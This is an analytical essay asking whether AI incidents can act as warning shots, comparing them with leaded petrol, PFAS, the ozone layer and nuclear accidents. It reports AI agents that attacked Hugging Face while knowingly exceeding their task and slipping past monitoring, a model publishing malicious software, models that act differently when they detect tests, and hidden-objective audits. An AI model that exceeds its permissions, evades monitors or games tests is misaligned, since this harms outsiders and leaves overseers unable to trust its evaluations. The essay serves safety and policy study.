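Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

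Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn enough from the failures they do see. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. When a chatbot encourages somebody's delusions, nobody can trace the behaviour to such a specific fault. The two writers say the developer retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning why it happened.

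This seems a little too pessimistic after 2026. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face identified likely causes, including impossible tasks and training that rewarded persistence. But those are the conditions in which the agents misbehaved, and nobody has explained what happened inside the model when one agent joined the attack and another refused. Without that explanation, we can't be sure which other conditions would produce the same result.

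Gwern's essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* explains why early signs would look feeble. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. A weak system's attempts at manipulation will look amateurish, and people may laugh at them as they would at a small child who threatens to kill somebody. This happened with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and people made jokes and songs about it.

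Gwern connects this with *normalisation of deviance*, in which people get used to a fault because it has not hurt anyone yet. Each time nothing happens, they feel safer and take a little more risk. He notes that reports on plane crashes and industrial explosions nearly always uncover a series of such warning signs. This is true, but these reports, like the *Late lessons* histories, start from a disaster and work backwards, and an inspector would probably also find overlapping faults at a steelworks that never blew up.

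### Why they might teach enough

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from small failures because organisations adopt technology gradually. They argue that an AI system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before anybody lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before it could run a factory.

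Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. For more than two decades, developers tested the cars in slightly more realistic conditions, collected data, improved the software and repeated the process, because safety limited how much they could expand at each step. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was partly responsible for the difference. But they describe only four companies, and social media, which they also discuss, developed very differently. People still dispute what harm social media products cause, so the companies had less reason to fix it.

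They don't think deception changes the argument much. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help people detect it. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, which nobody can do with a dishonest employee. There is some evidence that this helps. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. But a goal planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

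A related view is that accidents are mainly useful as cases to study, the way investigators study a crashed airliner. Engineers can't foresee every fault, and a real failure lets them examine one in detail. This works best when each accident is small enough to survive and investigators get all the records. But companies hold the records of AI incidents, and they have mostly decided for themselves what to show outsiders.

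Some researchers also reject the idea that AI will pass quickly from being too weak to frighten anyone to being too strong to stop. Different systems will have different goals and face different situations, so some will probably make clumsy attempts to steal money or threaten their users, which would provide plenty of visible failures to study. But developers would deal with the clumsy systems first, and might eventually be left with the ones that wait for a better chance.

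Gradual adoption is a weaker safeguard inside the companies that build AI. Hospitals and banks may wait for years of evidence, but a developer uses its newest models before anyone else does, sometimes giving them broad access to its computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had not first been used for less important work.

The deeper disagreement is about whether a system's behaviour in small matters represents its behaviour in large ones. It probably does for a fault such as excessive persistence. An agent that breaks rules to finish an impossible exercise may well break them to meet a sales target, and there is no reason to expect it to wait for a better opportunity. But a system with a concealed goal would behave well at every early stage, so its record would not show how it would act when more was at stake. The argument from gradual adoption fails in that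 case.

The agents of 2026 look much more like the first kind. They wrote down what they were doing, admitted in their reasoning that it was unethical, and left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Patient deceivers would hardly have behaved like this. But incidents only reveal systems that fail openly, so a hundred more like this one would not rule out a hidden goal in some other model. Bostrom's argument has a weakness too. If it is compatible with both good and bad behaviour, ordinary testing can never count against it, and researchers need other evidence, such as examinations of a model's internals.

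### Which AI failures are most informative?

The shared-cause test roughly ranks failures by how much they reveal about larger ones, rather than by how much harm they do.

| Kind of failure | Evidence of a larger failure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model knowingly exceeds its instructions, and does so again when researchers vary the set-up | Strong | The tendency goes wherever the model goes |
| Monitoring or containment fails | Strong | The same safeguards would have to stop something worse |
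| A flaw affects everybody who uses one model | Strong for more of the same harm, weak for other kinds | All the copies share it |
| Criminals misuse a model | Moderate | It shows what people will attempt, but a bigger crime may need skills or materials they lack |
| One company sets up a test or product badly | Weak, except about that company | The cause is local |
| A model gives a wrong answer in ordinary use | Usually weak | The mistake rarely shares a cause with a catastrophe |

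Most real incidents belong in more than one row. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents knew they were exceeding their task, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop them. Both facts are more informative than the loss of a few private files. A local mistake can also become more informative when other companies repeat it. If several companies leave their tests connected to the internet, investigators should look for a habit the industry shares, because one careless team can't be the cause.

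The number of remaining defences matters only in combination with the harm that would have followed if they had failed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented murder tip to the Philadelphia police, only a spam filter kept it from detectives. That made it a very near miss, but the likely result without the filter was some wasted police time, or at worst suspicion of an innocent person. The malicious software package that Mythos 5 published did more damage and could have done far more, because anybody could download it while it was available.

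A clean record is the hardest evidence to interpret. Ten million ordinary tasks without a failure are good evidence about the next ordinary task. We learn less from them about rare situations, and almost nothing about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. We also learn little about how a model will use new powers. A model that has only answered questions has had no chance to empty a bank account, so its owner should start a new record when it gains access to one.

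## Where does the comparison between AI and pollution hold, and where does it fail?

We can learn about AI from the pollution cases only where the two work in similar ways. They are alike in who bears the harm and who holds the evidence. The comparison is weakest when we assume that the hazard stays the same. Lead was as poisonous in 1980 as in 1925, but a developer may replace an AI model within months.

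### Who compares them, and why

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, used the comparison to answer critics of a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More than 100 AI professors, among others, had signed the statement, and Brauner and Chan had helped collect the signatures. The critics said it distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Brauner and Chan replied that climate change requires people to deal with air pollution and natural disasters now and also to prevent worse weather later. They thought present and future AI harms shared root causes: nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend, and competition pushes companies to release it without enough checks.

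Brauner and Chan's argument works better for institutions than for engineering. One American health system used an algorithm that estimated patients' need for care from the cost of their past care. It discriminated against Black patients because the health system had historically spent less on them. Designers could correct this by predicting illness instead of cost, but that wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into a server, just as cleaner burning removed coal smoke but not carbon dioxide. An independent audit, which they also recommend, might catch both faults.

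Other writers offer political lessons. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, recommends patience and building organisations that will be ready when technical solutions arrive. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's essay from summer 2026, warns against fixing on a single threshold. Many people came to see 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, so in 2024, the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The essay suggests that arguments over when AI will match human abilities could lead people to see that date in the same way.

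### Who pays, and who holds the evidence?

AI companies can harm outsiders, much as polluters do. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to its servers. Brauner and Chan describe how the Dutch tax authority, using risk profiles created with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. But many of the people whom chatbots may have harmed were the companies' own customers, who could stop using the product, whereas people in cities could not avoid breathing lead.

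*Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. In this respect, AI is more like leaded petrol or PFAS, which also have few producers, than carbon dioxide. This should make AI easier to regulate for now, but it also leaves most of the evidence with those few companies.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares some demands for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry promotes research that casts doubt on a risk and then says the evidence is too weak to justify action. The paper presents three statements without their sources and asks readers to guess which is about AI. The statements come from a doctor who testified about tobacco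 in 1965, a 1990 paper opposing climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of the US Congress opposed a Californian AI bill.

The statements do sound alike, but the similarity is little help in judging whether the people who made them were right. Someone who asked for better evidence against saccharin in 1977 would have sounded much the same, and the warning about saccharin turned out to be a false alarm.

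Casper and colleagues are more convincing about who produces the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could come out in court. Wilbur Tennant's lawyer could prove what DuPont knew about PFOA only because the company had kept records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from energy companies' internal climate research, and recommends using an industry's expertise while having outsiders check its claims.

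*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that companies overwhelm American regulators with technical information. The researchers used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that companies control regulators through public comments alone. But citation counts cannot show which comments changed an official's mind, and outsiders cannot cite test results that companies keep private.

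Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it. In 1925, a ban on leaded petrol would have been substantive regulation, and a duty to keep testing garage workers' blood would have been process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason for governments to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation, since rules that make companies keep records and report incidents produce the missing evidence.

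Opponents of such duties worry that they will burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork usually costs much less than a ban, and that stricter rules would follow only if lawmakers found the new information persuasive. They are mostly right, though officials can misread ambiguous information, and the same paperwork burdens a small company more than a large one.

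### What builds up, and what can people undo?

A model running on its developer's servers is a poor match for a stock pollutant, which stays in the environment and can keep doing harm after emissions stop. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, the flattery stopped, though its effects on users may last longer.

Published model weights are a much better match for pollution. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights. In one way, published weights are worse than lead, because somebody had to mine and refine every tonne of lead, while anyone can copy a model for almost nothing. But a published model can become less dangerous as people repair the software flaws it can exploit, whereas lead in the soil stays toxic.

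Some harms also add up even though no substance builds up. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of hiring software that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. Suppose it cuts their chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent. Somebody who applies for 20 jobs can expect 1.8 interviews instead of two and would never notice. A million such people would lose 200,000 interviews between them. The losses stop growing when employers switch the software off, but the applicants don't get back the interviews they have already lost.

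### Can anyone measure the dose?

Toxicologists can measure how much lead is in a child's blood and compare it with the child's test scores. The *forever chemicals* essay recommends learning from toxicology, particularly from the Red Book, a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps: establishing whether a substance can do harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. It also separates these steps from the political decision about how much risk to accept.

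Even with chemicals and radiation, the second step causes long disputes. Suppose that 100 units of something give one person in 100 cancer. If the risk is proportional to the dose even at low doses, one unit gives cancer to one person in 10,000, or 1,000 people in a population of 10 million. If doses below ten units are harmless, one unit gives cancer to nobody. The same high-dose data fit both assumptions, so the estimate depends largely on which one the analyst chooses.

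Researchers don't yet have a sensible unit for a dose of AI. They can count the hours people spend with a chatbot, but that treats an hour of recipes the same as an hour of encouragement for somebody's delusions. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* rightly notes that warming can be measured objectively, unlike AI's capabilities and risks. But a better measure wouldn't end the arguments. The *forever chemicals* essay quotes the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who attacked chemical risk assessment for "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" and feared that ever finer measurement would become a permanent excuse for delay.

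Harm is sometimes easier to attribute to AI than to a pollutant. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face through the agents' own messages, whereas PFOA leaves no record of where it has been. But when a chatbot user dies by suicide, or a job candidate never gets an interview, investigators face the same problem as the C8 Science Panel in West Virginia. They may be able to show that a product raises the risk across a large group, but not which individuals it harmed.

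### Speed, substitutes, benefits and rivals

| | Pollution | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Leaded petrol took about seven years to dominate the American market, and its harm took decades to prove | General-purpose AI gained almost a billion users in a few years, and some failures unfold in days | Partly |
| Substitutes | Refiners had other ways to improve petrol, and clean energy is often cheaper than coal | Many users could keep an older model, but a safer one may do less | Partly |
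| Benefits forgone | Somewhat better engines from lead, and much of modern life from fossil fuels | Possible medical and scientific advances as well as convenience | Better for fossil fuels than for lead |
| Rivalry between states | A country that banned lead gave its rivals little advantage | Governments fear falling behind in military and economic power | Poorly |

Solar power eventually became cheaper than coal, so even people who didn't care about the climate had a reason to switch. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to have the same commercial advantage over unsafe AI. This seems too general. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, though they have less reason to pay for one that avoids harming strangers.

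The same essay expects AI safety to cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. That is probably true of direct spending, but direct spending excludes what people lose while they wait for a delayed product, and the essay concedes that slowing AI sacrifices useful applications. *Notes from the other existential risk* puts more emphasis on this loss, remarking that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. But fossil fuels did heat hospitals and power ambulances, so the contrast with AI is smaller than the remark suggests.

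It is harder to judge whether the comparison holds for rivalry between countries. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, yet China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The essay suggests that Americans may be too quick to treat China as a permanent adversary on AI. But China had a commercial reason to make solar panels, and it remains the largest emitter of greenhouse gases. A government that held back its most capable AI would have nothing comparable to sell, and it would have to trust that its rivals were holding back too.

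### A model can change while a chemical stays the same

Lead's properties were fixed, so what doctors had learned about lead by studying painters still applied to motorists, and officials only had to work out how much lead people would absorb. The evidence against lead grew stronger over the decades because every study, in any country, was about the same metal.

Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster. The *forever chemicals* essay admits this limit to its own comparison. The physics of radiation is stable, it says, whereas minor changes to a model can alter how safe it is. Suppose that an agent does something harmful in ten of every million tasks, and that people give it 10 million tasks a day. That makes 100 harmful results. If use then grows to 200 million tasks a day and the agent stays the same, as lead would, there will be 2,000. But by then the developer has probably released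 a new version:

- If it does harm in one task per million, there will be 200 harmful results a day, and the old warning was ten times too high.
- If it has new powers and does harm in 30 tasks per million, there will be 6,000, and the old warning was three times too low.

Both kinds of mistake have already happened, at least roughly. In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reported that most experts thought AI models could not carry out programming or research projects lasting several days on their own. Thirteen months later OpenAI's agents spent days organising the attack on Hugging Face. Evidence that AI might help novices make biological and other weapons had also grown in just the three months between the report's draft and its final version. Anyone reassured by an older model's failures would have been relying on outdated evidence.

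Alarming evidence also goes out of date. In Anthropic's simulated test, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5. A law written to stop the Bing chatbot of early 2023 from threatening people would have targeted a product that Microsoft had already changed.

The nearest equivalent in the history of pollution is the replacement of PFOA with newer members of the PFAS family. Each new compound needed its own tests, and companies could say that the findings about the old one did not apply. But each compound stayed the same after its release, whereas an AI developer can change a model already in use without changing its name. The ability to change a model is also an advantage, because a developer can try to train out a dangerous tendency, which is impossible with a toxic metal.

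How long a warning stays useful therefore depends on what caused the problem. A particular model's tendency to make threats may disappear with the next update, but a training method that rewards persistence, or a monitoring team that doesn't understand its alerts, can keep causing problems across many models. Microsoft's silence about Bing mattered because an explanation of what had gone wrong might have helped the people who built later chatbots, even after the threats had stopped.

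As the California report also noted, models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes evidence from tests harder to trust. A model might do something harmful in 2 percent of cases in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure a rate of 1 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent of them, researchers will measure 0.2 percent and report an 80 percent improvement, although the new version is as dangerous as the old one.

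Unlike a pollutant such as lead, a car can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Examining records of real use would help with AI too, since a model is less likely to mistake real use for a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it or knowing.

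Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Claude models may have done when they broke into real companies while writing that they were in a simulation.

### Choosing a precedent

Arguments from history usually take the form that *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates with cigarettes. In that example, cigarettes need regulation and AI is sufficiently like cigarettes in the relevant ways, so AI needs regulation too. Nearly all the disagreement is about which similarities are relevant.

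The essay refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who thinks people too often mistake analogies for arguments and tend to choose whichever analogy suits their view. Someone who expects AI to turn on its owners may compare it to a chimpanzee raised by a human family, though they could also compare it to a golden retriever. Barnett would rather people argued from detailed claims about AI systems themselves.

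He is right that no comparison can show how a particular model will behave. But comparisons are harder to do without when we ask how companies and governments behave, because we have a long record of them dealing with dangerous products and hardly any record of them dealing with advanced AI. The remedy for selective examples is to also collect cases that don't fit the argument, as Hansen and Tickner tried to do with false alarms.

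The choice of analogy can affect policy. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which that choice influenced internet policy and AI law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals for managing catastrophic AI risks, even though nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology and AI has uses throughout the economy. According to the *forever chemicals* essay, people who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly want arms control, while those who compare it with electricity want investment.

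How people respond to an AI incident depends partly on which case from pollution and energy history they compare it to. Suppose an agent has broken out of a test and harmed an outside company. Someone who thinks of leaded petrol will want to stop the agent's release until independent researchers have studied it. Someone who thinks of coal smoke will worry that the developer will secure the test environment but leave a less visible fault in the model. Someone who remembers the reactor closures after Fukushima will ask what customers would use instead, and whether it would be any safer.

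Which precedent applies depends on facts that people can check. The lead precedent fits best when release is hard to reverse and people have a decent alternative, for example, if a developer is about to publish the agent's weights and an older model can do most of the same work. The coal precedent applies if the agent still exceeds its instructions after the developer repairs the test. The reactor closures are the better guide if hospitals already depend on the agent and would have to replace it with something that makes more mistakes.

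## What makes governments act on a warning?

Americans went on using leaded petrol for another seventy years after the Bayway deaths of 1924, while the London smog of 1952 led to an Act of Parliament within four years. Both events frightened people, so fear alone can't explain the difference.

### A problem, a solution and the right moment

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found three processes, which he called streams, that ran mostly separately, although he had expected problems to lead to solutions.

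In the first stream, people start to see something as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anybody wants them. The third is politics, where elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. Kingdon thought that major change usually happens when all three streams meet, which he called a *policy window*. Windows tend to close quickly because attention moves on. Much therefore depends on *policy entrepreneurs*, people who spend years promoting a proposal and attach it to whichever problem is in the news.

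The smog fits this account well. Coventry and Manchester had already set up smokeless zones, so the British government could copy an existing policy. When it hesitated, Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP, introduced his own bill and withdrew it only after ministers promised a government bill.

In 1925 leaded petrol was a recognised problem, but the American Surgeon General had no legal power over petrol. Acting was also politically awkward, because his service belonged to the Treasury. The Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, came from the family that controlled Gulf Oil, a distributor of the fuel.

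Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than to use for prediction. We can say the policy window was open whenever a law passes, and we can usually find something that was missing when one fails. The account is still useful for working out what a warning lacks.

### How governments dealt with the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to handle. It also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone:

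Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but many American consumers quickly stopped buying CFC sprays, and manufacturers offered pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community settled for a 30 percent cut.

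Cutting CFCs from spray cans was easier than limiting their other uses. Companies kept selling more CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics, and by the mid-1980s world production was roughly back to its 1974 level. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. When the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses in 1980, producers and their customers formed a lobby group to oppose them. After Ronald Reagan was elected that year, regulation looked unlikely, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes.

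The science also seemed to become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. An observer that year might reasonably have considered the ozone warning a false alarm.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent. They could show this because the station had measured it since 1957. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted such a large loss, because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice crystals in polar clouds.

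Governments had signed a treaty on the ozone layer in Vienna two months earlier. The treaty required no cuts, but it meant diplomats already had a place to negotiate them, under the United Nations Environment Programme. The Reagan administration was divided. Newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred to recommend hats and sunglasses. George Shultz, the secretary of state, backed strong controls, as did economists who had seen the EPA's estimates of the costs and benefits.

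On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before anybody had established what caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through it that month, and the evidence they collected that chlorine was responsible came out after the signing. Because the cause had not been established, the negotiators had officially set the hole aside. People still disagree about how much it influenced them, though it surely made the issue harder to ignore.

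DuPont had changed its position in 1986, when it supported international limits and said that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. American companies also feared that Congress would restrict only them and leave European competitors free to sell. The solution was therefore only partly ready, and companies finished developing it because the treaty gave them a reason to.

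Even then DuPont did not stop voluntarily. Early in 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old promise, and its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Within weeks, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs.

The protocol also put pressure on countries to join by banning members from trading CFCs with non-members. A country outside the treaty lost suppliers and customers, and factories had less reason to move there. India and China still refused to join until rich countries agreed to pay for part of the switch away from CFCs. Governments set up a fund for this in London in 1990, and both countries joined within two years. Members then tightened the limits repeatedly. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and other countries by 2010, with small exceptions.

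Every country has ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the substances it originally covered. According to a United Nations assessment completed in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Some substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

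### Why carbon dioxide was harder

Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, using estimates of what each would cost the United States and what the country would get in return. The estimates are in billions of 1985 dollars for ozone and 1990 dollars for climate.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
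| The same CFC cuts by the US alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |
| The same carbon cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country had acted. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it would have got back about four cents for each dollar. The Reagan administration could therefore support the ozone treaty out of self-interest, while American politicians who supported Kyoto were asking voters to pay for benefits that would go mostly to other people.

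Both estimates are open to question. Most of the ozone benefit comes from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on each death avoided. The Kyoto estimate counts only the treaty's first cuts, which were modest, as the Montreal Protocol's first cuts were. Many economists also now think that each tonne of carbon dioxide does much more damage than the figure used in that estimate. But a higher estimate of the damage would not change who pays for the cuts and who benefits from them.

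The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that countries have few means of forcing one another to keep a promise, so a treaty has to make joining and complying in their interest. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions and the fund. Similar trade restrictions for carbon would have to cover almost everything made with fossil fuels. The European Union has started with a small part of this, charging for the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement.

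Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly blames the weakness of climate agreements on disputes over who is responsible, conflicting interests, and governments' inability to win support for expensive measures.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people fled. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

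After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December to inspect plants and compare their performance. Companies took part voluntarily, but a poor inspection embarrassed them in front of the others.

After the Three Mile Island accident, other countries sent observers and revised their own training, but they signed no treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could fix the faults itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending teams to review safety at plants that invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it also published voluntary guidelines on how countries should warn and help one another after a nuclear accident.

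Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation, and under Swedish pressure Moscow admitted there had been an accident. Fallout contaminated farmland across Europe.

Five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help. Diplomats worked this fast because they could build on the guidelines from 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA and was more willing to attend its meetings than a conference called by Western governments. Nuclear operators also set up a worldwide association modelled on the American institute.

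The two conventions required rather little, however. They did not oblige anyone to build safer reactors, and the Soviet Union never compensated its neighbours. A separate treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that governments can agree quickly to warn one another, but weaker evidence that a disaster will make them accept limits on a valuable technology. The Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating in 2011, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding plan.

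### Five conditions, and how far to trust them

People who compare these cases to prepare for an AI crisis usually find that a warning is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions:

- An institution that governments trust already exists.
- Everyone can see what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments have reasons to cooperate.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.

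The ozone hole roughly met all five conditions by 1987, although its cause was still in dispute. The Three Mile Island accident fell short because it caused no harm abroad. COVID-19 spread worldwide, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments competed for vaccines and argued over where the virus came from. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join.

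Chatham House studied the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017. Its partly overlapping list of factors includes how people frame the event, who has recognised authority to act, what procedures already exist, and whether the important players' incentives align. WannaCry is the closest of the three to an AI incident. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in one day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but hardly any international rules followed, because no institution was responsible for making them.

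These lists are sensible, but the evidence behind them is thin. Like the *Late lessons* histories, they rely on cases chosen because they were well documented, often discussed or usefully different from one another, not on a random sample of warnings. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so four or five cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. The lists are a more reliable guide to what governments should prepare than to how they will respond.

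### Would an AI disaster persuade anyone?

Some advocates of halting the most advanced AI development have asked which events might bring about a halt. Their criteria resemble the five conditions, with more emphasis on public opinion. The event has to happen early enough for a response to help. It should be shocking, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to harms that grow gradually. The public has to blame AI for it and turn against further development. Finally, advocates need a policy ready to propose.

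Meeting all eight criteria would be difficult. An event with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each one would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. The criteria overlap, so the real chance could be higher, but some disasters would still fail at least one. For example, a pandemic caused with the help of AI would shock people, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved.

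Governments seem to respond more to visible disruption than to the technical seriousness of an incident. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

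The Hugging Face attack meets some of these criteria better than others:

| Criterion | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Happens early enough | Probably, since OpenAI could still stop its agents |
| Shocking | Partly, because nobody was hurt |
| Sudden | Yes, it took days |
| Unexpected | More so for the public than for security researchers |
| Blamed on AI | Yes, though many people also blamed the company |
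| Turns people against AI development | Some, while others want better defences |
| Policy ready | Several, and their supporters disagree |

The list is clearly biased toward a halt as the right response, so money spent on better security counts as a failure even if the evidence supports spending it. The list also requires only that people believe AI caused the event, so a false alarm could count as a complete success.

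Campaigners for a pause make a related argument, that a disaster persuades only people who already understand what it would mean. Suppose an AI system in charge of hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. The campaigners conclude that nobody should hope or wait for such a disaster, and that explaining the danger has to come first.

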